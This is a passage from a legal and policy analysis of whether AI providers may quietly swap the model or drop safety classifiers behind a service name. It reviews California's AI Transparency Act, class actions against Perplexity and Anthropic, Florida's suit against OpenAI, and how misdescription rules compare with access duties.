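Since August 2026, California's AI Transparency Act has required providers with more than a million monthly users to embed hidden data in images, video and audio, where feasible, giving the AI system's name and version. The requirement does not cover text, so written advice on storing a toxin would not carry this information, although a picture of the toxin's molecule would. Extending the rule to text would be a much smaller step than designing a new one, but a name and version still would not identify the classifiers or hidden instructions.

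### Complaints and lawsuits

The lawsuit closest to the cheaper-model case is a proposed class action that two users filed against Perplexity, an AI search company, in federal court in northern California on June 17, 2026. According to Daily Journal's *Perplexity sued over alleged cuts to premium AI subscription benefits* (2026), they allege that the company cut access to Deep Research for $20-a-month subscribers and rerouted queries through less capable models without adequate disclosure. Konnath (2026), in *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim*, adds that the alleged cuts came partway through fixed-term subscriptions. Both reports appeared the day after the filing, before any court could rule.

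In another proposed class action, Isabelo Pascual sued Anthropic for charging full subscription fees during a period of worse service. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had acknowledged technical problems in March and April that weakened Claude Code's reasoning and made it lose context. The complaint does not depend on another model having answered, so the case would be a useful test of whether a service's name implies a level of performance. Pascual's claims were still allegations when the report appeared in August.

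Florida's suit against OpenAI is more relevant to missing safeguards. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while it gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings. In the complaint, filed on June 1, the Florida Attorney General also says that tens of thousands of users in the state are under 13. If Florida wins, a company that calls its service safe could be liable for missing safeguards even if it never promised a particular classifier. But the state does not allege that OpenAI secretly removed a classifier.

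Other complaints have not reached a court. In *There's been no official announcement, no consent*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users alleged that GPT-5 was answering under the GPT-4o label, and one said they had complained to the FTC. The agency does not have to act on such complaints. The MarkTechPost commentary found no case that settles whether it is legal to change the model behind a name, and *Kahn*, the most advanced of these suits, concerns usage limits.

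### How these rules compare with access duties

Access duties and rules against misdescription differ in whom they cover, what someone has to prove and how much becomes known in advance:

| Rule | Who must comply | What someone must prove | What comes to light before a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access duties | Mainly powerful providers | Worse treatment than a comparable customer, or a missing record | Audit results and routing records, if required |
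| FTC Act, section 5 | Most businesses | A misleading and material claim or omission | Nothing |
| Contract | Any seller | A promise, a breach and usually a loss | Only what the contract requires |
| Directive 2019/770 | Sellers to EU consumers | An apparent fault, after which the seller must prove conformity | Notice of changes, if the seller obeys |
| Slamming rules | Telephone carriers | A switch without verified consent | The new carrier's name on the bill |
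| SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | A false safety statement or missing publication | Published safety reports |

A customer who claims that a service was misdescribed can avoid the difficult argument about market power. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed ChatGPT users' antitrust claim that Microsoft had undermined OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud. The subscribers in *Kahn* got further without having to show that Anthropic dominated a market. The facts of the two cases are too different for a close comparison, but a customer who received a substituted model would have good reason to start with a misdescription claim.

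The main weakness of most misdescription rules is that somebody has to notice the problem. Users who complained about Claude in April 2026 had to share anecdotes and test results to work out what had changed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). The problems Anthropic later acknowledged in Claude Code suggest that some of these users were right. Most customers cannot spend weeks investigating, and a missing safety classifier would leave far fewer clues.

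A lawsuit can force a provider to hand over its routing logs, but American plaintiffs usually get them only after their complaint has survived a motion to dismiss. Kahn and Smith could calculate the gap in usage from their own accounts, but a customer whose answers only seem worse has to make a plausible case before seeing the logs that might prove it. By then the provider may have deleted them.

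A duty to name the served model in every response would make the older laws against misdescription easier to use, because a false name would be strong grounds for a deception claim against any seller. The customer would still need evidence that the name was false.
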